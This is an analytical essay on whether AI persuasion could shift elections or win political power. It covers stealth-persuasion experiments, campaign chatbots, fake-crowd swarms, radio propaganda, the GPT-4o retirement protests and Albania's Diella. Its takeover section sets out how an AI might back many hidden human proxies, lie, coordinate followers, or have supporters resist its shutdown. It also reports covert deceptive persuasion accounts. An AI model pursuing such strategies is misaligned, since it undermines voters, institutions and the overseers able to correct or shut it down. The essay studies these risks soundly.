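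After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention UBI. It should have been an easy subject for the assistant, since few Americans have fixed opinions about it and it bears on everyday worries about money and work. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. Overall, the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

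The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally differ from one another.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

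Velez and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a message has to reach people before they can accept it. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the message. But limited exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did see it was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suspect that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. A typical stealth conversation included about 54 words on UBI, compared with 212 in the open argument.

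Even with this restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and its members were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and more users would notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This drew a lot of attention, which a company trying to persuade users secretly would want to avoid.

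The experiment makes it very unlikely that a company could swing a tenth of its users on an issue like UBI by quietly adding one instruction, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. The interval for the monthly payment runs up to 3.7 points, and the researchers say that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. They tested only an instruction, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or slant its answers when users ask about a candidate. But voters' opinions of well-known candidates are probably harder to move than their opinions of UBI. The researchers dropped a survey planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

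### Why reach matters so much

A message that changes the minds of one in a hundred people who see it will change 50,000 minds if five million people see it. A message five times as persuasive will change only 5,000 if it reaches 100,000 people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually varies more than persuasiveness, as in this example. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

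If so, an AI that argues better than every human campaigner has improved the less important of the two factors. It can write to millions of people at once, but they still have to open the message and keep replying. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms and messaging services increasingly require users to prove who they are, so an AI may be unable to contact the people it wants to persuade.

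Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning, allowing for people who never receive the message. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* But they found that traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign can buy more television time whenever it has the money, while a chatbot needs voters who are willing to talk.

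Sending people a message doesn't guarantee that it will affect them. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment by Thad Kousser and colleagues with about 148,000 voters around Houston, Texas. A statistical model had identified these voters as conservatives likely to distrust how elections are run. For several weeks before an election, the campaign targeted about half of them with reassuring videos, text messages, television spots and postcards. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, but this campaign did not increase trust.

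### A rough estimate

A simple formula combines these considerations:

shift in support = effect per conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts until election day × share that opponents don't cancel

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, describes an American experiment in which about one participant in 25 reported a change in voting intention, so 4 points is a generous figure for the effect. Roughly a third of the effect lasted about a month. Suppose that, in a race between two well-known candidates, a campaign persuades one voter in ten to have a proper conversation with an AI about a month before the election. If the other party's efforts cancel half of the remaining effect, the shift is 4 × 0.10 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.07 points. The gap between the candidates changes by twice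 as much if every persuaded voter switches from one to the other.

| Scenario | Effect, in points | Reached | Lasts | Not cancelled | Shift in support | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known candidates, a month before, both sides use AI | 4 | 10% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Well-known candidates, last week, only one side uses AI | 4 | 10% | 4/5 | All | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Little-known candidates, last week, only one side uses AI | 10 | 50% | 4/5 | All | 4 | 8 |

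In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. The first scenario would have shifted the margin by about 8,000 votes, fifteen times what Al Gore needed. In 2024 Donald Trump won the state by about 13 points, a margin that even the third scenario couldn't have overturned.

Apart from the effects and the one-third figure, these inputs are guesses, and some of them probably aren't independent. The people most willing to discuss an election with a chatbot are likely to be those who follow politics closely, and they are hard to persuade. If so, multiplying an average effect by the share of voters reached would overestimate the total effect. And in a race as close as Florida's in 2000, many small factors, such as the weather, could have changed the result. A small effect can decide such an election, but it doesn't give anyone dependable control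 over elections, because nobody knows years in advance which ones will be that close.

The formula has to change for a company that secretly biases its own chatbot, because the stealth experiment's 1-point figure already averages in people the message never reached. If half the electorate used this one chatbot as much as the paid participants did, the shift would be about half a point. At the top of the confidence interval, it would be nearly two points. That would be enough to decide many elections, if voters are as easy to move on candidates as on UBI and nobody discovers the instruction.

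### When both sides have AI

The estimate depends on what opponents do. Suppose two parties have chatbots that each produce 4 points of support per conversation, and one party reaches 40% of voters while the other reaches 20%. The first party gains 4 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.2, or 0.8 points. It would gain the same amount if both parties reached 40% of voters but the rival's chatbot produced only 2 points per conversation. If the rival had no chatbot, the first party would gain 1.6 points.

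A party can therefore gain more by depriving its opponent of AI than by having a better model. It could do this by getting the government to restrict AI, or by making a deal with the company that both parties depend on. But Hackenburg and colleagues think that if good models stay cheap and widely available, they might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

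Opponents can also reply without AI. A newspaper can expose a false claim, and a rival candidate can raise it in a widely watched debate. This is harder when a chatbot makes the claim in a private conversation, since opponents may not know what it said. But if a campaign tries to persuade millions of people this way, some of them will take screenshots.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used it because he wanted more voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

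Some campaigns use AI text messages both to try to change voters' minds and to learn what they care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that collect voters' concerns for use in later messages. Some people in the texting industry doubt that AI will make much difference, because they consider political texts a limited and annoying tool.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and some voters have also consulted them on their own initiative about how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A chatbot could plausibly have the most influence in these races, because the voter knows almost nothing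 about the candidates and has asked for help. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot may instead select information that reinforces a voter's existing views, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

However, political conversations are a small part of what people do with AI. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Primary elections increased the political share by around 20%. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September, when elections and voting made up 0.51% of American conversations and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

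Many people can discuss an election with AI even if only a small share of conversations are about it. Someone who has ten conversations a week for the eight weeks before an election has 80 in all. If each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election, about a third of such users will have at least one that is. Politically engaged users probably have most of these conversations, so the true proportion should be lower.

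Another concern is that chatbots' answers may be inaccurate or biased. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the tools were becoming more accurate and that most voters wouldn't otherwise spend hours on research, though he thought chatbots probably favoured the more vocal candidates. A group including the political scientist Adam Berinsky tracked chatbots' answers about the elections, but told Hsu (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*) that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias.

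Figures published so far measure how much people used AI in the midterms, but not how many votes it changed. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's habits more than it transforms them. They think most people will still read little political news, whether a person or AI writes it, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

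### Fake crowds

A campaign can influence people without arguing with them if it changes what they think others believe. Suppose 200 residents discuss a proposed dam online, with 140 in favour and 60 against. If someone adds 120 fake residents who oppose the dam, 56% of the participants will seem to be against it. A councillor who reads the discussion may then decide that the dam is unpopular, and supporters may stop speaking up, even though no real resident has changed their mind.

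Fake accounts have done this for years, often clumsily. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes several levels of automation. A simple botnet repeats messages on a schedule. More advanced operations give each account its own personality, but people still direct most of what the accounts do. In an *AI swarm*, the accounts coordinate with little or no human direction.

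*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that swarms could fake a grassroots consensus across left and right. They could also harass journalists and politicians with thousands of different, apparently spontaneous messages. They could flood the web with text that future AI systems then learn from or quote, so that a false consensus reaches people who never saw the swarms' accounts.

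A swarm's influence on what people believe about others matters most when they want to coordinate. Soldiers in a coup try to guess what other soldiers will do, and someone thinking of joining a banned demonstration wants to know how many others will be there. A secret ballot reduces this pressure because voters can privately ignore the apparent majority. But supporters of a small party may still abandon it if they think it has no chance, and donors like to back candidates who seem to be gaining ground.

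Swarms still need an audience. Ten thousand accounts that follow only one another don't have one, so the operator has to get real people or a platform's recommendation system to spread the posts. A language-only AI could write everything the accounts post, but it would need tools or human helpers to open thousands of accounts and get past identity checks.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how discovery can undo such a campaign. Călin Georgescu, whom few had considered a serious contender, came first in the first round with about 23% of the vote. The government then released intelligence documents describing a coordinated effort to promote him on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Nobody has established how many votes the promotion won him. He never took office, because the court had the authority to cancel the result and other institutions accepted its decision.

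### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Radio gave earlier propagandists a reach that chatbots lack. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio's political effects by comparing places with different access to it. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the broadcasts. Within five weeks, during the campaign for the last election in which other parties could compete, radio was helping the Nazis.

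The technology and most of the listeners were the same in both periods, but control of the broadcasts had changed, along with who could keep opponents off the air. Later, antisemitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, and fewer where it had been weak. A broadcaster has to send the same message to both kinds of place, whereas a chatbot could adapt its argument to each person, which might avoid some of the backlash. In experiments so far, however, tailoring has added little to AI's persuasiveness.

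During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM encouraged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, and Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference to estimate the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). He attributes about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect was indirect, because militia violence also increased in villages near those that could receive the broadcasts.

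It is appalling for a radio station to cause a tenth of a genocide, but that share also implies that most of the killing would have happened without the broadcasts. Straus (2007) interviewed perpetrators for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* and found that face-to-face recruitment mattered more to most of them than radio did. Soldiers, officials and militias were already organising the killing, and the broadcasts increased it.

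*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes a later experiment in Rwanda, in which some communities spent a year listening to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered normal and some of their behaviour. This supports the idea behind fake crowds, that people may act differently when they change their minds about what their neighbours think. But Paluck's participants listened in groups and could see how their neighbours reacted, which is more convincing evidence of local norms than posts from strangers.

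These studies suggest that one-sided control of a widely used channel matters more than unusual eloquence. A single company whose assistant answered most of a country's political questions would come closer to having that control than a campaign with the world's most persuasive texting bot. But none of the studies measured AI, and radio in the 1930s and 1990s had fewer competitors than a chatbot has now.

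### What winning an election would leave undone

Elections can turn a small amount of influence into a great deal of authority. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which made him president, and officials who had voted for Gore followed Bush's orders without having to be persuaded. Someone who could reliably add a percentage point or two of support in close races could gain such authority by persuading relatively few people.

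An AI that got a human proxy elected would still have no such authority of its own. It might threaten to campaign against a proxy who stopped taking its advice, but that threat would be weak if most of the AI's effect on voters had faded and other parties had their own chatbots.

Even a candidate who wins an election gains only the powers of the office. In March 1933 the Nazis controlled the radio and the police in most of Germany, and hundreds of thousands of storm troopers terrorised their opponents, yet they won only 44% of the vote and needed a coalition partner for a majority. Hitler gained the power to make laws without parliament later that month, when the deputies passed the Enabling Act. By then the government had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and storm troopers stood inside the building during the vote.

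Today, an elected leader who wants unchecked power has to deal with legislators, judges, senior officials and military commanders, most of whom will still be in their posts just after the election. A chatbot could win over millions of voters without changing the mind of any of these people.

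## Could an AI gain power by winning over a few people?

An AI could gain political power without persuading millions of voters if it had the trust of someone who already governed them. It could also start with the head of an AI company, or with a small group of followers who tried to put one of their own in office.

Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant reputed to be a holy man, met the Russian imperial family in 1905, and the empress came to believe that he could relieve her son's haemophilia. When Tsar Nicholas II left the capital in 1915 to command the army, she pressed him to appoint ministers whom Rasputin favoured, and he appointed several. But in 1914 Nicholas had ignored Rasputin's most important advice, which was to stay out of the war. In December 1916 conspirators led by a prince murdered Rasputin to end his influence.

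Choi Soon-sil, a friend of South Korea's president Park Geun-hye, held no public office but edited Park's speeches and used the friendship to get money from large companies. In October 2016 journalists reported finding drafts of the speeches on Choi's tablet computer. Huge crowds demanded that Park resign, and parliament impeached her in December.

Rasputin and Choi both lost their influence once enough other people objected, but by then Rasputin had spent eleven years at court and Choi had had more than three years of Park's presidency. That is ample time for an adviser to carry out a plan.

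### The argument from human proxies

An AI might get more than a confidant's influence if it helped a human proxy to take power. The argument that this could happen doesn't assume that AI can control minds:

1. People have taken over states largely by persuading and organising others.
2. An AI could become at least as good at both as they were.
3. It could back many human proxies at once, drop those who failed, and wait for a crisis that gave one of them a chance.
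4. A proxy who took power could order people to build whatever the AI needed.
5. Therefore, an AI that only produced language could gain power over a state by winning over a few people.

Twentieth-century dictators lend some support to the fourth premise. Stalin couldn't do whatever he liked, but he ordered his subjects to build an atomic bomb and they did. The premise also assumes that a new dictator would keep doing what the AI wanted once they no longer needed its advice.

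The first premise may overstate what persuasion can do. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. Hitler was the same speaker in both elections, but by 1932 the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work. An AI as persuasive as Hitler might therefore fail to gain power in a stable country. But it could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and by November Lenin was running the government.

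Most would-be revolutionaries never take power, so the argument needs many proxies. Suppose each has a 1% chance of taking power within ten years. If an AI backed 100 of them in different countries, and their chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If each also had an independent 2% chance of exposing the plan, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. These numbers are invented, but any such plan becomes harder to keep secret as the AI adds proxies. An AI could keep each proxy ignorant of the others, though investigators who found one would have a reason to look for more.

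People in politics also react to manipulation, unlike software. A flaw in a program can be exploited on every copy until someone fixes it, but ambitious people are always watching for signs that someone else is gaining power. Some dictators have still taken power, often because their opponents reacted too late or failed to unite during wars and depressions. AI could itself cause such a crisis, for example by putting many people out of work.

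Another difficulty is that human persuaders usually offer money, jobs or friendship as well as words, and an AI limited to language starts with no money or jobs to give.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. A market maker in finance buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to someone else, and earns a small margin, so everyone gains without deception. Similarly, an AI could tell an ambitious mayor whose policies suited it that a seat in parliament was about to fall vacant, and help with the campaign. Binder expects very intelligent models to be far better than people at finding such bargains, so honest persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could be. But bargains require overlapping interests, and few would offer a colonel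 enough to justify risking execution.

If everyone had an equally persuasive AI, rivals for power might hold one another back, as opposing campaigns might in an election. But if three candidates for president all relied on the same model for strategy, that model would be advising the winner no matter which of them won.

### How persuasive could AI become?

How much an AI could achieve through persuasion depends on what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and separates it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for Forethought's newsletter, counts both as persuasion. Linch also includes changing what people think others will do, such as convincing a general that all the other generals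 support a coup. The broader definition is more useful here, since an AI trying to seize a state would have little reason to avoid lying.

*Superhuman persuasion* means being clearly more persuasive than the most persuasive people. The term doesn't imply mind control. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, the former Chinese premier. The table shows where this level falls on a longer scale of persuasive ability.

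| Level | What an AI could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Explain a well-supported idea convincingly, but not talk someone into a favour | AI has passed this level |
| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a good car salesman or a determined friend | Strong for short typed conversations, weaker elsewhere |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | Some attached or deluded users, but no movement that an AI set out to build |
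| Mass charisma | Do this with millions of people at once, using a different approach for each | None, and tailoring has added little in experiments |
| Hypnosis | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | None |
| Control of behaviour | Get anyone to do anything their body can do | None |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat elite debaters in short chats, but that doesn't make it as influential as a charismatic leader. Changing someone's rating of a policy is much easier than changing what they live for. Famous leaders also had help that a chatbot may lack, including street posters and audiences who were already looking for someone like them.

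The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the top of the scale is possible. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he was confident that the most intelligent being in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way." He is probably right. Hypnotists need willing subjects, and can't make even them do just anything. Researchers can fool image-recognition software with tiny changes to a picture, but they find those changes by inspecting the software or testing it thousands of times, and nobody can do either with a voter's brain.

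Caplan's example doesn't settle whether an AI could gain power, because Lenin gained it without ten magic words and an AI might not need them either. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI systems no more capable than people could still prevail, because copying software is so quick that they would soon outnumber humans. Caplan wasn't worried as long as people had programmed the machines to serve human ends. His answer gives a reason to think AI wouldn't try to take over, but it doesn't address whether an attempt would succeed.

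However, limited communication can stop even a very intelligent AI from winning someone over. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a decent amateur if it plays with only half its pieces. An AI with 500 words to win over a stranger may be similarly helpless, since it knows almost nothing about them and can only write. The limit matters less over a longer period. Someone who writes 500 words a day to a chatbot will have given it 365,000 words after two years, the length of several novels, and may have asked its advice about most of their private troubles.

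In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of role-playing games, known as the *AI box* experiments, to show that an AI confined to a computer could get out using only words. He played the AI and tried, in a text conversation of about two hours, to persuade another person to release it. The other player could win by refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, then won one and lost two of three more games for higher stakes. The rules kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check why three players gave in. All five had volunteered, knew they were talking to Yudkowsky, and could release him without harming anyone. The games are very weak evidence about AI, but they do suggest that people who feel sure nothing could change their minds can be wrong.

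### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Some users have become so attached to a chatbot that they acted on its behalf. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a warm model that many people loved, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, but this small group may not explain the campaign's success. Many other users complained too, and a company has a commercial reason to listen when paying customers want an old product back.

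The success didn't last. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, despite continuing protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts collected from August 2025 to March 2026.

According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, a GPT-4o supporter proposed in October that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People could then run it on their own computers, and OpenAI could never withdraw it. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would want its supporters to ask for this.

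*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model built for emotional closeness is itself a safety concern, because it can lead them to oppose the model's withdrawal. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to recruit its users. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that did try to recruit people could win far more support. It might, but open recruitment could also put people off. In the eight-week stealth experiment, users rated the assistant as more biased even though it raised its cause in only a few conversations.

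If Anyone Builds It also compares an AI confined to a company's servers with crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. The comparison is imperfect because those bosses usually had money, gunmen and a reputation for violence before they went to prison, and GPT-4o had none of these.

### Do devoted users hold useful positions?

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 would follow almost any instruction from it. That gives it 100,000 followers. But if only 20,000 of its users hold posts that would matter in seizing a state, and they are no more susceptible than anyone else, we would expect two of them to be followers, probably in different countries.

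Staff at AI companies may be more exposed to AI persuasion than most people because they spend so much time with the models. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said that it asked him for a lawyer and that he invited one to his home to talk to it. Google was the one company that could have given LaMDA what he thought it wanted, but he couldn't convince it to. It put him on leave and later dismissed him. GPT-4o also had at least one opponent inside OpenAI. Wu quotes a member of the technical staff who called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

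Delusions can make people more devoted to a chatbot, but they usually make them less useful to an AI seeking power. During long conversations, some users have come to believe that a chatbot was divine, or that they and the chatbot had made a historic discovery. A few have wrecked their lives over these beliefs. A chatbot that tends to agree with people can feed them, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. But some of these users were probably ill already, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many such cases there are.

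In England, a man named Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and police arrested him before he reached her. He seems to have been planning an attack before he used the chatbot, so it encouraged him more than it recruited him.

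Followers without important jobs could still be useful if someone organised them. A programmer, a lawyer and a campaign manager who would otherwise never have met might work well together if they all trusted the same chatbot to introduce them and divide up the tasks. Gathering a crowd can be easy, since hundreds of people once turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in AI-written text. But GPT-4o talked to each user separately, without a plan connecting the conversations. An AI that could coordinate its users would be more dangerous, even if it were no more charming.

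An AI would gain the most by winning over a head of government, because officials and soldiers already follow that person's orders. If it worked through a company leader instead, the government could stop the company, which is the obstacle Torges describes.

It would be valuable for an AI to win over the head of the company that develops it, who has a say in how the company trains it, what it may do and whether to shut it down. That person also has reasons to think well of the product. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk predicted that many people would "get one-shotted" by very persuasive superintelligences, and added that he might be one of them.

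### Laboratory persuasion and the real world

Outside the laboratory, most attempts at AI persuasion have been less impressive than the experiments. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) ranks AI between the average person and the average professional across all kinds of persuasion, including building relationships and movements. For single typed conversations in a laboratory, Linch ranks it higher, between professionals and the best people alive. Linch gives real-world evidence more weight than laboratory results because AI persuasion has had so little visible effect in the real world. Businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, and much less eagerly than software companies have.

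Tadepalli gives examples of the difference. In the 2026 midterms, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if it texted 10,000 people, about 170 would reply and 17 to 34 would stay that long. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations described five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

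Tadepalli explains this by saying that people outside experiments can ignore the message. That is much less reassuring when a president asks a chatbot for advice every morning, because the president has chosen to listen.

Linch does describe one striking success outside the laboratory. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people invite others to argue with their opinions. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and these reached the 98th percentile. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch thinks the percentile matters less than how easily the AI lied, because anyone using AI to seize power would probably lie as well. But the result may not apply to generals, because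 few of them ask strangers to change their minds as the forum's users do.

Linch still considers persuasion one of the most important AI abilities to worry about, because AI could soon persuade better than any human, and many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take over would require it. Persuasive AI could also do great harm without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs while people were making decisions about advanced AI, or by locking in values that they would have rejected after more thought.

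How much an AI would need human followers depends partly on which abilities it gains first. In 2023 Sam Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. After reports in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch became somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion would come before fully automated research. If automated research comes first, an AI might be able to design robots and break into computers before it could out-argue every politician, and it would then have less reason to rely on people who might change their minds.

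## Could an AI govern by advising officials or deciding for them?

Officials could hand power to an AI because its advice is good or saves time, without anyone tricking or threatening them. Suppose an official who awards contracts for road repairs *consults* an AI about a confusing bid and then decides alone. After the AI has been right for some months, the official reads its recommendation first and departs from it only when something looks odd, which is *routine acceptance*. The ministry notices the faster work and sends more files. If the load rises from 60 files in an eight-hour day to 600, the time for each falls from eight minutes to 48 seconds. The official still signs every award but no longer checks them. Finally, the government changes the rules so that the AI's recommendation takes effect automatically, which is *formal delegation*.

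Only formal delegation requires a change in the rules. Officials can gradually take the earlier steps without anyone deciding that they should. One reason is that an official who wrongly overrules the AI has to explain that decision, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI.

In *Lavender* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham published intelligence officers' accounts of an extreme case of people approving a machine's recommendations with little review. The officers said that early in the war in Gaza they spent about 20 seconds on each person an Israeli system had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that the system chose targets and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

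Governments formally delegated decisions to computers before chatbots existed. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make decisions about benefits as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania seemed to go much further by naming an AI system, Diella, as a minister. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had launched Diella as a chatbot that January, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prime Minister Edi Rama made it responsible for public procurement and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reported. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's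 programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions about the virtual minister, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused. The court held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the decree's wording has legal effects only for the prime minister, according to the ruling printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

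The court published its full reasons a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity that processes data for tenders. Because Diella isn't legally a minister, the rules on who may become one don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. The opposition lost the case, but the ruling makes it hard for officials to defend a contract by saying that Minister Diella approved it.

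Diella doesn't seem to be deciding tenders either. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. In November 2026, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Humans will continue to make the decisions, according to the government's summary of the speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

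Even so, Diella's planned role is larger than "human decision-making" suggests. In the same speech, Rama put the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids under its supervision, so the official who signs the award may have only one sensible bid left to choose.

Rama could presumably have Diella switched off, since AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. Diella is also only as trustworthy as the people who run it, who can take bribes even if an AI can't. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody had been indicted as of August 2026.

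In October 2025, Rama also announced 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party (McCarthy Tétrault, *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, 2025). The Socialists have a majority. If they came to rely on assistants run by his government, legislators who are supposed to check the prime minister would depend on him for their briefings.

### Candidates, party leaders and chatbots in office

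No AI has come close to winning an election. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and received about 3% of the vote. Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament that year as the human representative of "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth won no seats in the summer of 2025 and announced that September that an AI would become its leader, with a doctoral student as its human representative.

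People already in office have used AI with more effect. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill about stolen water meters. His colleagues passed it unanimously before he told them that ChatGPT had written it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. An AI ethics researcher objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. The United Arab Emirates went further and announced that an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026.

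| System | Who holds the legal authority | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Diella | The prime minister and procurement officials | The prime minister, through AKSHI |
| VIC and AI Steve | The human candidate, if elected | The candidate or the supplier |
| Path to Rebirth's leader | The party's human officers | The party |
| The Emirati cabinet adviser | The human ministers | The government |
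| A politician's own chatbot | The politician | The politician, by not using it, or the supplier |

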